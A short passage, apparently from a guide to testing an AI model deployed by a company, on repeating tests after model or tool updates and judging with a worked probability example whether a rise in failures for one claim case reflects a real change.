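The company should therefore keep using the same model version if its provider allows this. After any change to the model, the host program or the tools, it should repeat the tests and compare the new results with the old ones for each case. Suppose the late claim for 99 failed in none of 25 runs before the update and fails in three of 25 afterwards. If the update had made no difference, three failures among the 50 runs would all fall in the second group about 12 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence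 of a change. With five failures, the chance would be 2.5 percent. In either case, the tester can run that claim another hundred times with each version. If the provider has already withdrawn the old version, the tester can compare the new results only with the stored traces.
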